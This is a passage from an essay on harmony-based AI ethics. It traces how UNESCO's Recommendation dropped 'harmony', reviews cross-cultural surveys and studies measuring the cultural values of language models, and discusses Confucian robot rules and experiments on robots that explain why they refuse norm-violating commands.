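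English was the main language of drafting, though a Saudi foundation supported Arabic interpretation for the April session. The May version carries the note "English only", and the working paper and September draft were also originally in English. Anyone who wanted to bring in *he*, *wa* or ubuntu therefore had to find an English paraphrase that the other experts would accept, which translators later had to put into Chinese or Arabic. Much of the meaning can be lost in this process, including the difference between harmony and mere agreement.

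A few governments funded the work. Japan paid for the working paper, the drafting that followed and the second negotiating session, while the Netherlands and Kuwait supported the first session. Donors can have influence that the minutes don't record, but Japan did not get everything it wanted. It asked to leave open the question of legal personality for AI, and the request was only noted in the rapporteur's report, as other objections were.

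### When an independent expert joins a delegation

Yi Zeng, who proposed the harmonious AI principles, helped write the draft as one of the 24 independent experts. Zeng then contributed to the negotiations as a representative of China, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs.

UNESCO had promised that the group would decide for itself what to write, but members could still have a stake in the result, because people who know this field well tend to work for somebody in it. Kroplewski, another of the coordinators, had represented Poland in the OECD's expert group. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim has advised the Saudi government on AI and sat in its Shura Council, according to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, though she may not have held these roles at the time. Edson Prestes of Brazil volunteered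 for the engineering body IEEE, according to IEEE RAS's *Member in the News*. Such connections help experts judge what governments and engineers will accept, but also give them interests to promote.

The preambles of the May and September drafts both list notable AI principles from outside government, including the Montreal Declaration, IEEE's work and Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. In June 2021 the governments moved the list to an annex of the rapporteur's report. By then it had lost Zeng's principles but kept every other item from September. Geingos does not explain why. The list is a small sign that an expert could get their own or a colleague's work into the preamble, but that a seat in the later negotiations was not enough to keep it there.

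Self-censorship is a greater danger than self-promotion. An expert who expects to represent a government next year has a reason to leave out anything that government would dislike, and the other experts may never learn what was left out. Nothing suggests that Zeng did this, but UNESCO could have removed the doubt by barring drafters from joining national delegations that negotiate the same text. That rule would be easy for China, which has many AI ethicists, but hard on a small country with only one, who might be the best person both to draft and to negotiate.

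### Other ways of choosing the authors

IEEE instead had volunteer committees write *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first edition appeared in 2019. Each committee drafted a chapter on its own topic, and IEEE published two earlier versions for comment. No government had to agree to the text, so the committees could include ideas a foreign ministry might have struck out, but those ideas also lacked any government's endorsement.

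The OECD included officials in its expert group from the start. On its list of participants, 33 of the 55 members belonged to national or European Union delegations, none of them African. Others came from trade unions, universities, civil society and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. The chair, Wonki Min, was a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the OECD's committee on digital economy policy. The experts' proposals went to that committee, and then to the OECD's Council, where member governments decide by mutual agreement. Including officials early saves time because the governments that must agree have already heard the arguments. But governments outside the OECD, whatever their traditions, had little part in the process.

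The United Nations has since separated choosing experts from negotiating principles. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and the Secretary-General proposed 40 members, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports. Three UN bodies, including UNESCO, had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed the 40 in 2026 to three-year terms in their personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. They assess what AI is doing and might do, so they do not need 193 governments to agree on a list of values.

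Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their employers, but they keep their jobs. One member, Yutaka Matsuo, chaired the committee behind the Japanese researchers' guidelines and now chairs the Japanese cabinet's expert committee on AI strategy. Another, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

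## What became of harmony in UNESCO's text?

Harmony was one of the values in the Expert Group's first draft of the Recommendation. By the time governments adopted the text eighteen months later, that value had a new name and the word "harmony" no longer appeared in the paragraphs under it, though much of what the experts had written there remained. The table compares the draft UNESCO released in May 2020 with the September draft and the adopted text, published as UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

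| | May 2020 | September 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the value | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| The "greater whole" | Diminished when others are diminished | The same | Thrives when all its parts are enabled to thrive |
| Relations with others | Free of conflict and violence | Peaceful, "tending towards consensus" | Peaceful, "tending towards care" |
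| What AI must not threaten | "Harmonious coexistence" of humans and nature | "Harmonious coexistence" of humans, non-humans and nature | "Coexistence" of humans, other living beings and nature |
| Human rights and autonomy | Absent from this value | Absent from this value | Both added |

### From consensus to care

The September draft has the fullest account of harmony. In paragraph 23, UNESCO's experts called for an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity" and a permanent search for "non-conflictual, peaceful relations, tending towards consensus with others". The adopted text keeps the bond of solidarity but drops "non-conflictual" and replaces consensus with care.

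Whether this is a loss depends on which idea of harmony one holds. Wiredu, who wanted a parliament to act only when every member agreed, would probably have preferred the September wording. Confucius associated mere agreement with petty people, and Chenyang Li thinks harmony needs some tension, so "non-conflictual" was a poor description of *he*. The minister who defended deleting a nurse's post about faulty diagnostic software could also have used that word to accuse her of stirring up conflict. Under the adopted wording she has the better case, because she was looking after her patients.

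A drawback of care, however, is that it doesn't require consulting everyone, as seeking consensus does. Some parents and welfare offices, for example, care for people without asking them anything. The adopted paragraph 22 partly makes up for this by giving AI actors (the people and organizations that develop or use AI) a "participative" role as well as an enabling one. It is unclear whether "participative" means that the public should take part in companies' decisions or only that companies should take part in building a peaceful society.

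The sentence about the greater whole changed too. Both of the experts' drafts describe every human as belonging to a whole "which is diminished when others are diminished in any way". In the adopted text, the whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". The drafts' wording is very similar to that of Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, who wrote in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999) that people with ubuntu see themselves as part of a "greater whole", so that humiliating anyone else leaves them "diminished" too.

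The new wording is more cheerful but weaker in one respect. Suppose a new computer system pays a town's benefits faster but wrongly accuses one family of fraud. The old wording implies that the whole town has already lost something, whereas the new wording says only that the town would thrive if everyone could, which leaves open how it is doing now. The word "enabled" does suggest a duty to give people what they need, which the old sentence lacked. "Constituent parts" is an odd phrase for people, and sounds more like the holism that Metz rejects than "others" did.

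Dropping "harmonious" before "coexistence" lowered the standard, because countries can coexist without having any dealings with each other, as Laozi's two neighboring countries did. The September draft also included "non-humans", which could cover robots as well as animals. The phrase that replaced it, "other living beings", leaves out AI systems unless one accepts Zeng and colleagues' description of future AI as a "cognitive living system". Delegates may not have had machines in mind when they approved the phrase, but it leaves little support in the Recommendation for a harmony that includes AI as a partner.

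Paragraph 22 now makes the whole value consistent with human rights, and under paragraph 24 AI must not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making". The experts had protected human rights elsewhere in their drafts, but not in this value. They had also given a communal reason for not turning people against each other, that it would harm humankind "as a collective", but UNESCO's text no longer includes it.

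Paragraph 24 refers to "human beings and communities", and on a natural reading it protects the autonomy of both, so individual rights have not pushed out the community. A family that prefers to make medical decisions together could appeal to it, at least while all its members agree.

### Ubuntu without the name

During the negotiations, the United Kingdom asked where paragraph 23 came from. In response, the rapporteur's report from UNESCO states that ubuntu inspired it. As support, the report cites Moeketsi Letseka's translation of the saying about persons, Mbiti's summary line and a passage from Ramose, who writes that neither the individual nor the community can pursue its purposes without recognizing that they are bound to each other.

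Ramose's point gives priority to neither the community nor its members, so UNESCO's explanation is closer to the views of Gyekye and Metz than the African Union's later phrase is, which places the community above its members.

The national strategies that Yilma read never name ubuntu, but all of UNESCO's member states accepted a paragraph that it had inspired. This may be the widest official acceptance the idea has had, although the paragraph doesn't contain the word. A Polish official who reads about a "bond of solidarity" might think of the trade union Solidarity, and a Catholic might think of the Church's social teaching. Leaving the word out probably makes the paragraph easier to accept, but it also means that officials who have to interpret it have no particular reason to consult African philosophers.

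Summaries can lose even more of the value. *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a set of slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, shortens it to "peace and coexistence", leaving out justice and interconnection. The Japanese word for peace, *heiwa*, contains the character for *wa*, but it is the ordinary word, so using it doesn't imply a reference to Prince Shōtoku.

The answer to the British question explains the content of paragraph 23 but not why the experts chose "harmony" as a heading. They could have taken the word from ubuntu, from Confucian thought or from ordinary diplomatic English. Zeng was one of the coordinators and Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African, was the chair, but no public record seems to show who proposed the word.

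### Who took the word out?

The rapporteur's report does not describe the change of name, but it helps to date it. Delegates' consultations in June 2021 covered only the preamble and paragraphs 26 onwards, so they had probably dealt with paragraphs 22 to 24 in April. The report does not list those three among the paragraphs still in brackets after the April session. The revised draft by UNESCO's staff went to member states in March, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021). "Harmony" therefore most likely disappeared in the staff's revision or in the April negotiations.

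There is a hint that the change came in the revision. In April, Global Partners Digital criticized a reference to "just" societies in the revised draft, and that reference resembles the adopted paragraph 22, in which AI actors should "ensure peaceful and just societies". But the September draft already had a sentence about "peaceful, just and inclusive societies" in its section on transparency, and the group may have meant that one.

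No available record shows which government, if any, asked to remove "harmony", or why it was removed. The written comments from 48 governments might explain this, but they do not appear to be public. Attributing the removal to Western suspicion of China or indifference to African philosophy is therefore speculation.

The three paragraphs already had their final wording in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June. Russia, China and others proposed further technical amendments at the General Conference in November, but Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) reports no substantive change. Nothing in its account suggests that China asked for harmony to be restored to the text.

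Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which were named in both of the experts' preambles, had also disappeared by June 2021. Delegates wanted a preamble without long lists, because lists go out of date and always omit something. But they also wanted a record of the documents the experts had based their work on, so they moved three of the lists to an annex of the rapporteur's report. Iran wanted the lists deleted altogether, arguing that there was no consensus on their content.

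The annex omits Zeng's principles, so it is an incomplete record of what the experts drew on. A political objection could explain the omission, but so could a clerical error. Lack of space does not explain it, because UNESCO added several items that were not in the September draft, including the Global Partnership on AI and the Freedom Online Coalition.

Only one deletion has a recorded reason, the removal of "harmonizing" AI law. A Confucian could have supported that removal, since making every country's law alike would be closer to *tong* (sameness) than to *he* (harmony).

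### Communities in the rest of the text

Communal ethics can appear in a text under other headings, and revisions to the rest of the Recommendation strengthened it in some places and weakened it in others. The September draft protected every human being from physical, economic, social, political and mental harm. The adopted paragraph 14 extends this protection to every "human community", adds cultural harm, and rules out subordination. Paragraph 47 now calls for respect for Indigenous peoples' self-governance of their data. Indigenous participants in the 2020 workshops, who had complained that UNESCO was consulting them too late, could at least use this provision.

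By contrast, the final text gives Van Norren's case for group privacy less support than the draft did. In September, UNESCO's experts had asked for privacy to be protected "both at the personal and collective level", but the adopted paragraph 32 omits that phrase. The phrase would have helped the villagers whose anonymous health records an insurer wanted to buy.

UNESCO's final text also omits the experts' statement, under the value of diversity, that "any homogenizing tendency should be monitored and addressed". This would have applied to a music service that gradually led a whole country to listen to the same few hundred songs. The statement came closest in either draft to Yanzi's objection to seasoning water with water, though the experts did not present it as Confucian.

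Another addition protects individuals from their communities. Paragraph 26 of the adopted text opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, neither of which the September draft mentioned. A town that used AI to score its residents on neighborliness would go against the Recommendation, even if it cited ubuntu as the reason.

### Local customs and human rights

Paragraph 65 covers what governments should do about local customs. In May 2020, the experts wanted AI actors to show "awareness and respect" for local customs and religious traditions, while staying consistent with human rights norms. In September they put human rights first in the sentence and respect for customs second. They didn't explain in either version what should happen when a custom conflicts with a right.

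Under the adopted paragraph, governments should take customs and religious traditions into "full consideration", but "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". "Consideration" is also weaker than "respect", since an official can consider a custom carefully and then decide against it.

If Iran and Russia had succeeded in removing the precedence of human rights, the text would have been close to its September position. Russia also asked to remove references to customs and religious traditions, which it would have had no reason to do if it were only defending tradition. With both deletions, the paragraph would have mentioned cultural diversity in general terms and left open whether human rights took precedence in a conflict. The rapporteur's report does not explain why either government wanted its changes.

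A minister who signed up to this text could not consistently claim that his country's preference for harmony exempts it from protecting free speech. He could ask critics to take local fears of panic into account. But paragraph 11 requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and deleting a truthful post about missed tumors would fail that test. The text would also support the woman who did not want her in-laws to see her genetic test result, because her right to privacy comes before their custom, even though the custom deserves consideration.

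"Due regard" is a vague phrase, and no court enforces the Recommendation. The paragraph also lets customs guide many decisions about AI, because in many cases no custom conflicts with a right. A care agency can follow local manners in deciding how its staff should talk to an old woman about her motion sensors, and a clinic can design its software so that cousins can join a consultation if the patient wants them there. Much of what Pak-Hang Wong hopes to learn from Confucian ritual is of this kind.

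### From text to practice

Global Partners Digital wrote in August 2021 that the finished text would have "significant normative value", though many governments had insisted that it was voluntary. In paragraph 49, UNESCO agreed to develop a readiness assessment, which helps a government work out how prepared it is to apply the Recommendation. It also agreed to support governments with a method for assessing the ethical impact of particular AI systems.

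Governments do not have to use either tool. During the June consultations, delegates added "interested" before "Member States", and they pointed to this wording when Russia asked for both tools to be available only "upon request". Several dozen countries have since begun or finished a readiness assessment. UNESCO describes the assessment method as one of several tools for implementing the Recommendation.

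Ubuntu has no visible place in the design of the assessments. Paragraph 49 lists the dimensions of readiness as scientific, technological, economic, educational, legal, regulatory, infrastructural, societal and cultural. An assessor could examine solidarity under "societal" or "cultural", but the paragraph doesn't require it. Uncalculated bonds of solidarity are also much harder to count than laws, engineers and internet connections.

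Still, an assessor who took paragraph 23 seriously could check whether anyone telephones people before software stops their benefits, and whether people refused by a bank's algorithm can take part in reviewing it. A country could do badly on both even if it had excellent data centers.

The Recommendation's most concrete provision about relationships is in its health policies, which call for government guidelines on how people interact with robots and how this affects relationships between people. That covers the widower whose children might stop visiting once he had a companion robot. Global Partners Digital, a group concerned with courts and surveillance, had understandably listed guidance on human-robot interaction among the draft's "more peripheral" subjects, but it is one of the central subjects for anyone who starts from relationships.

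The United States, which had only observed the negotiations on the Recommendation, rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 but will leave again on 31 December 2026. When the State Department announced the withdrawal in July 2025, it complained of "divisive social and cultural causes", UNESCO's focus on the Sustainable Development Goals and its admission of Palestine as a member. The department did not mention AI, although under paragraph 9 of the Recommendation, AI policy should serve those same development goals.

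The US withdrawal from UNESCO does not change the text of the Recommendation, which was never legally binding. UNESCO will lose about 8 per cent of its budget, which could leave fewer staff for assessments. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, will also no longer take part in UNESCO's discussions of the text. The remaining member states can still apply the Recommendation to the systems those companies sell them.

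## Do people and AI models differ by culture as the argument assumes?

Supporters of harmony-based principles often claim that people in East Asia and Africa want different things from AI than Westerners do, and that today's AI models express Western values even when they advise people elsewhere. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on both claims, but very little of it measures harmony in the sense of *he*, *wa* or ubuntu.

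### Whom should a car spare?

The largest study of how people think machines should behave is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Visitors chose which of two groups a self-driving car about to crash should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The dilemmas varied nine things, including how many people were on each side, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each one mattered by itself. For instance, being young rather than old raised a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

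The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one combines Latin America with France and some former French territories. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Respondents from individualistic cultures also cared more about saving the greater number.

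It is hard to tell from this how far apart the clusters are. Awad and colleagues compare them in standard deviations, which show how unusual a cluster is among countries. If nearly all countries gave similar answers, people in a very unusual cluster could still want self-driving cars to make almost the same choices as people elsewhere do. The researchers also found that countries culturally further from the United States tended to answer less like it. The correlation was moderate, at 0.49, so most of the variation has other causes. One may be wealth, since people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

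Almost half a million respondents also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. These made little difference to their answers, and none reversed any of the nine preferences. The groups therefore broadly agree, but people within the same group, such as two Japanese women of the same age and income, could still disagree completely.

The respondents were volunteers with internet access. A country could be included with as few as 101 respondents, while the largest sample had 448,125. The study covered little of Africa. None of the three clusters is African, and the researchers' description of them names no African country, so the study provides almost no evidence about people who live by ubuntu.

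It is not much better as evidence about *he* or *wa*. Awad and colleagues made all the characters strangers to the person choosing, but a Confucian would expect it to matter a great deal whether one of them was a relative or spouse. Each visitor also had to decide without consulting anyone. A weaker preference for sparing the young fits the Confucian respect for elders, but it doesn't show that anyone wants machines to promote harmony.

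### Do people want to control AI or connect with it?

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more relevant survey of 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each person read about an imagined AI system, such as one that manages a home, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what it does and to feel connected to it.

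| | Chinese | African American | European American | Variation that group membership explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 | 5 per cent |
| Importance of connection | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 | 17 per cent |

The group averages differ in the direction the argument predicts, but most of the variation is within each group. In a randomly chosen pair of one Chinese and one European American respondent, the Chinese respondent would care more about control about a third of the time. The Chinese respondents also valued control about as much as connection, so their answers don't show a willingness to give up one for the other.

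The groups differed much more over what AI should be like. Among the Chinese respondents, 82 per cent preferred an AI with feelings to one without, compared with 24 per cent of the European Americans. An AI that both gives and needs care appealed to 59 per cent of the Chinese and 17 per cent of the European Americans. Zeng, who wants humans and AI to adjust to each other, could reasonably cite these figures in support of his view.

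However, the samples were small, and the Chinese respondents were younger, richer and more often male than the others, though the differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for this. The study included nobody from Japan or Africa, and African Americans cannot represent Africans. The researchers also asked about connection with AI, whereas Pak-Hang Wong and Watsuji care mainly about connections among people. A widower who feels close to his companion robot would score high on Ge's scale, but a Confucian might worry that his children will visit less because he has the robot.

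Larger surveys cover a vaguer question, whether AI makes people excited or nervous. Across 32 countries, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, AI products make 62 per cent of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50 per cent.

Harmony is a poor explanation for this pattern, since Latin America is on the same side as Asia. The previous year's survey, summarized in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, suggested a simpler explanation, that excitement goes with people's economic outlook. Trust in government may matter too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asians are both the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it.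 Excitement is also compatible with almost any values, since a student may be excited about AI whether she expects it to help her leave her family's village or stay there.

Regional averages also hide how mixed people's feelings are. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more concern than excitement across 25 countries, but Ipsos reports that the same people often feel both. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had an AI interviewer question 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Sim, in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that hope and alarm did not divide people into camps but existed together "as tensions within each person". These people already used AI and agreed to talk to one, so they probably like it more than others in their countries do. Still, a country's average excitement or nervousness is a poor guide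 to how any particular person there feels.

### Placing a model on a map of human values

To test whether AI models reflect Western values, researchers usually give them questionnaires written for people and compare the answers with national surveys. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example. Its ten questions, on subjects such as God, abortion, national pride and respect for authority, come from surveys that cover more than a hundred countries. A standard statistical method reduces each country's answers to two scores, which place it on a map. One axis runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

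Tao and colleagues told five of OpenAI's GPT models to answer as an average human being, then placed the models on the same map and measured their distance from each country. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10). Finns are not typical of people worldwide, so GPT-4o's answers were inaccurate as well as a sign of bias.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, the distance between its answers and Jordan's fell to 0.36. The same instruction for Finland increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. So the model could imitate Jordanian answers that it did not give by default, but it overadjusted for some countries it already resembled.

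A model can fall on the Western side of this map and still give answers that favour harmony. Of the ten questions, only those on trust in other people and respect for authority are even loosely about how people should treat one another, and none is about adjusting to others. A person's religious belief or national pride, for example, does not determine how often they call their mother.

### How much do the measurements depend on the questions?

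Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such measurements are stable. They asked five leading models 180 survey questions, then changed only the format, for instance by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

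The preferences a model shows can also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another, and concluded that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they removed the neutral option. When they allowed "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

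They also instructed models to answer like people from each of 15 countries. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers were on average nearly twice as far from human answers as human answers from different countries were from one another. This counts against both claims in the argument, because the models did not express any one culture well and the human cultures were closer together than talk of separate civilizations suggests.

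Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such tests are worthless, and later work supports that view. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao's test with twelve models. Two couldn't be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, were in the self-expression half, but their exact positions were unreliable. A friendlier or more combative instruction moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the map.

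To measure this instability, Nguyen and Ahmad added up how much a model's answer varied when they repeated the question and when they reworded the instructions. They divided the total by the spread among the models' average answers. In 49 of the 117 cases they could measure, the result was greater than 1, meaning that this variation was larger than the differences between models.

This is a good reason to distrust any ranking of models from most to least Western, but a weaker reason to doubt that they all lean Western. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, they would differ so little from each other that even slight inconsistency in their answers would push the ratio above 1. A more serious limitation is that all the questions were in English, which might itself bring out Western answers.

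But changing the language does not seem to solve the problem. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3 in seven languages. Translation alone brought only Gemini's answers closer to those of people who speak the language, and only slightly. GPT-5.4 did best when they asked it to predict how someone from a given country would answer, which closed about a fifth of the gap between its answers and those of people there. Part of the gap would remain even for a perfect forecaster, because a model's single answer cannot match the range of answers people in a country give.

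Human questionnaires may not measure models' values at all. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, describe a study by Meyer and colleagues that compared 56 models with human respondents. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, but the models tended to agree with both, which suggests that their answers reflect a habit of agreeing rather than an underlying value.

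Didenko and colleagues therefore gave 20 models 224 short scenarios in which either choice was legitimate. A model's score could shift by more than a fifth of the scale with the topic, the language or the role it had to play, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same, which suggests that they have some lasting tendencies. However, the ranking might partly reflect the order of the options. The option that counted toward the score usually came second, so a model that tends to pick the second option would score high every time. No people took the test, so it cannot show which country a model resembles.

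The most practical evidence comes from the advice models give. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage, written as if from users in ten countries. The models generally favored personal choice, most strongly on marriage and women's careers, but advised caution about challenging a manager. Jeripity Venkata reports that the advice was more individualist than local opinion in most countries, above all in Nigeria. The exception was Japan, where the models treated users as more group-minded than the survey data suggested.

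The audit's comparisons with local opinion are doubtful. It uses question 45 of the World Values Survey to measure attitudes to divorce and question 75 to measure attitudes to gender roles, but in the wave it cites, question 45 is about respect for authority and question 75 is about confidence in universities. This problem doesn't affect the finding about the advice itself, but that finding relies on scores from two other AI models, which agreed only moderately.

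Other results don't fit the idea of a single Western bias. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of the scales. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the point models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. However, the languages did not group into supposed civilizations, such as Western, Islamic and Confucian, much better than chance.

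On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the second claim. By default, most models give secular, self-expressive answers that are more common in the West than elsewhere, and models made in China often do the same. The evidence doesn't show that a particular model is Finnish or American, or that it opposes harmony.

### Does it matter if the differences are small?

If better studies confirm that people disagree more within countries than between them, this would weaken the argument that AI should promote harmony in China or Nigeria because people there want it to. For example, a care robot that deferred to the eldest son because its owner was Chinese would misjudge what many Chinese families want, so its designers would do better to ask the owner.

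Small differences between countries can still matter when each country has to set a single rule for everyone. If 55 per cent of people in one country and 45 per cent in another want families to see a patient's test results, opinion in the two countries is nearly the same, but majority votes would produce opposite laws. Each law would leave almost half the population dissatisfied, which is a reason to let individual patients decide where possible.

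The philosophical case for harmony doesn't depend on these numbers, as Metz argued in defending ubuntu. A survey in Confucius's time might have found that most people thought feeding their parents was enough, but that would not have shown he was wrong to say children also owed them respect.

Popularity doesn't make a view right either. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between potential victims by age. The Moral Machine's respondents overwhelmingly wanted to spare the young. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that ignored this preference would face a backlash the first time a car sacrificed children, but they wrote that public preferences should not necessarily decide ethical policy. The commission would therefore need to explain its reasons to the public, as would a ministry that wanted care robots to follow Confucian ethics.

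## Can a machine be made to act on harmony?

Engineers building care robots to follow Confucian ethics would need those ethics in a form they could implement. In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, the philosopher JeeLoo Liu (2023) turned each of seven virtues from the *Analects* into a rule for future robots that make their own moral decisions.

| Virtue | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Fulfill its assigned role, before anything else |
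| Reciprocity | Avoid causing people what they least want, if it has another option |
| Trustworthiness | Speak and act in a trustworthy way |
| Righteousness | Judge each situation flexibly and do what suits it best |
| Humility | Be humble in manner and speech |
| Respectfulness | Respect its task and the person it is talking to |
| Humanity | Help people who are trying to become better, and refuse to help with immoral projects |

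Confucius advised people not to impose on others what they would not want for themselves. A robot has no wants, so Liu would give it a ranking of human preferences to consult. The ranking might treat radical injustice as worse than physical harm, and Liu accepts that a robot with a suitable role and ranking could join a revolt against such injustice. Trustworthiness is more flexible than a ban on lying, because the robot would learn it from many examples of how trustworthy people behave. Liu leaves out filial piety because a robot has no parents and special devotion to its designers could be dangerous.

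Under the loyalty rule, a robot's duties depend on its role. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Liu's robot diverts the trolley if it is the driver, because limiting the harm is part of its job, but does nothing if it is only passing by. Whether driver or passer-by, it would not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. By the same rule, a self-driving car should not sacrifice its own driver to save a busload of children.

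Tying duties to roles is recognizably Confucian, and it would stop a nursing robot from deciding whether a patient's life was worth living. But suppose a delivery robot passes the child in Mencius's example, who is about to fall into a well. Rescue is not its job and nobody has asked for help, so only the righteousness rule could require it to help. That rule requires the most appropriate action but does not specify what that is, so engineers would still have to work it out.

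Liu's *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project* asked people which virtue should take priority when two conflict, for instance when obeying an order would be wrong. It is sensible to ask future users this, but a survey is an odd way to fill gaps in an ethic that Liu calls elitist and recommends because it aims to produce superior beings.

All seven rules concern the robot's own conduct. None requires it to notice how the people around it treat one another, so a robot could follow all of them in a family whose members no longer speak to each other.

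### Robots that say no because of their role

Some engineers have built a small part of this. Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, describe a robot program that stores each norm as an action, a context, a relationship between two parties, and a label marking the action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. One norm forbids a teacher to give a student answers during an exam. When someone gives the robot a command, the program checks whether any norm forbids that action in the current context and relationship. If one does, the robot refuses. It can refuse without giving a reason, or it can mention the context ("you are taking an exam"), the role ("a good teacher should not give their student answers"), or both.

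The study recruited 120 people online and showed each of them four videos of a robot refusing a command. A student in an exam room asked it for an answer. Someone in an office asked it to tell Riley, its supervisor, to take out the trash. Someone in a machine shop asked it to fetch a toolbox that a teammate was using, and someone in a conference room asked it to keep a meeting secret from a friend. The viewers rated how much they trusted the robot, how intelligent it seemed and how well they understood its decisions.

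Overall, refusals with a reason did better than refusals without one, but the best reason depended on the robot's position. When the robot was a subordinate, it helped to mention its role, and when it was a teacher, it helped to mention the exam. Either reason worked for a teammate. For a friend, giving a reason improved people's understanding but nothing else.

Wen and colleagues rejected the idea that people like a robot that accepts a subordinate role and dislike one that asserts its authority, because viewers did not mind the teacher mentioning its role as long as it mentioned the exam too. They suggest that "I'm in the workplace" explained little to viewers who didn't know that Riley was the supervisor. Similarly, "a good teacher should not" may have implied that somebody other than the teacher could give out the answers. If so, role explanations often helped because they supplied a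 missing fact, which is a good reason for robots to mention roles but weak support for Confucian ethics.

Roles can also be used in reminders. In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies*, Wen, Kim and colleagues paid 316 Americans in four online experiments to count the words "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book about trades. Between the passages, a robot on video thanked some participants and told them to continue. It told others that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data, and told the rest that "a good paid research participant" helps researchers by providing good data.

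The researchers expected the rule about payment to work better in such a short session, but it never did. In one experiment, people who heard the role reminder and then filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to work counted more accurately afterwards. In another, the role reminder improved people's attitudes to careful work. These two effects came from 16 comparisons, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their findings may be false positives. They suggest that roles influence people who have a chance to reflect or practice. This is a Confucian idea, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

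A language model could also decide what a robot refuses to do and what reason it gives. Wen and coauthors (2024) gave GPT-4, now an old model, eight situations in which a command would break a social norm. It refused in most of them, and people tended to judge its responses appropriate even though its reasons differed from the ones people gave. But the reason does matter to people when they are asked to choose a response. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, varied how wrong a command was and how far it exceeded the robot's abilities. They concluded that a robot should consistently give the moral reason and, in some contexts, add that it couldn't have done the task.

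### African reasons not to maximize

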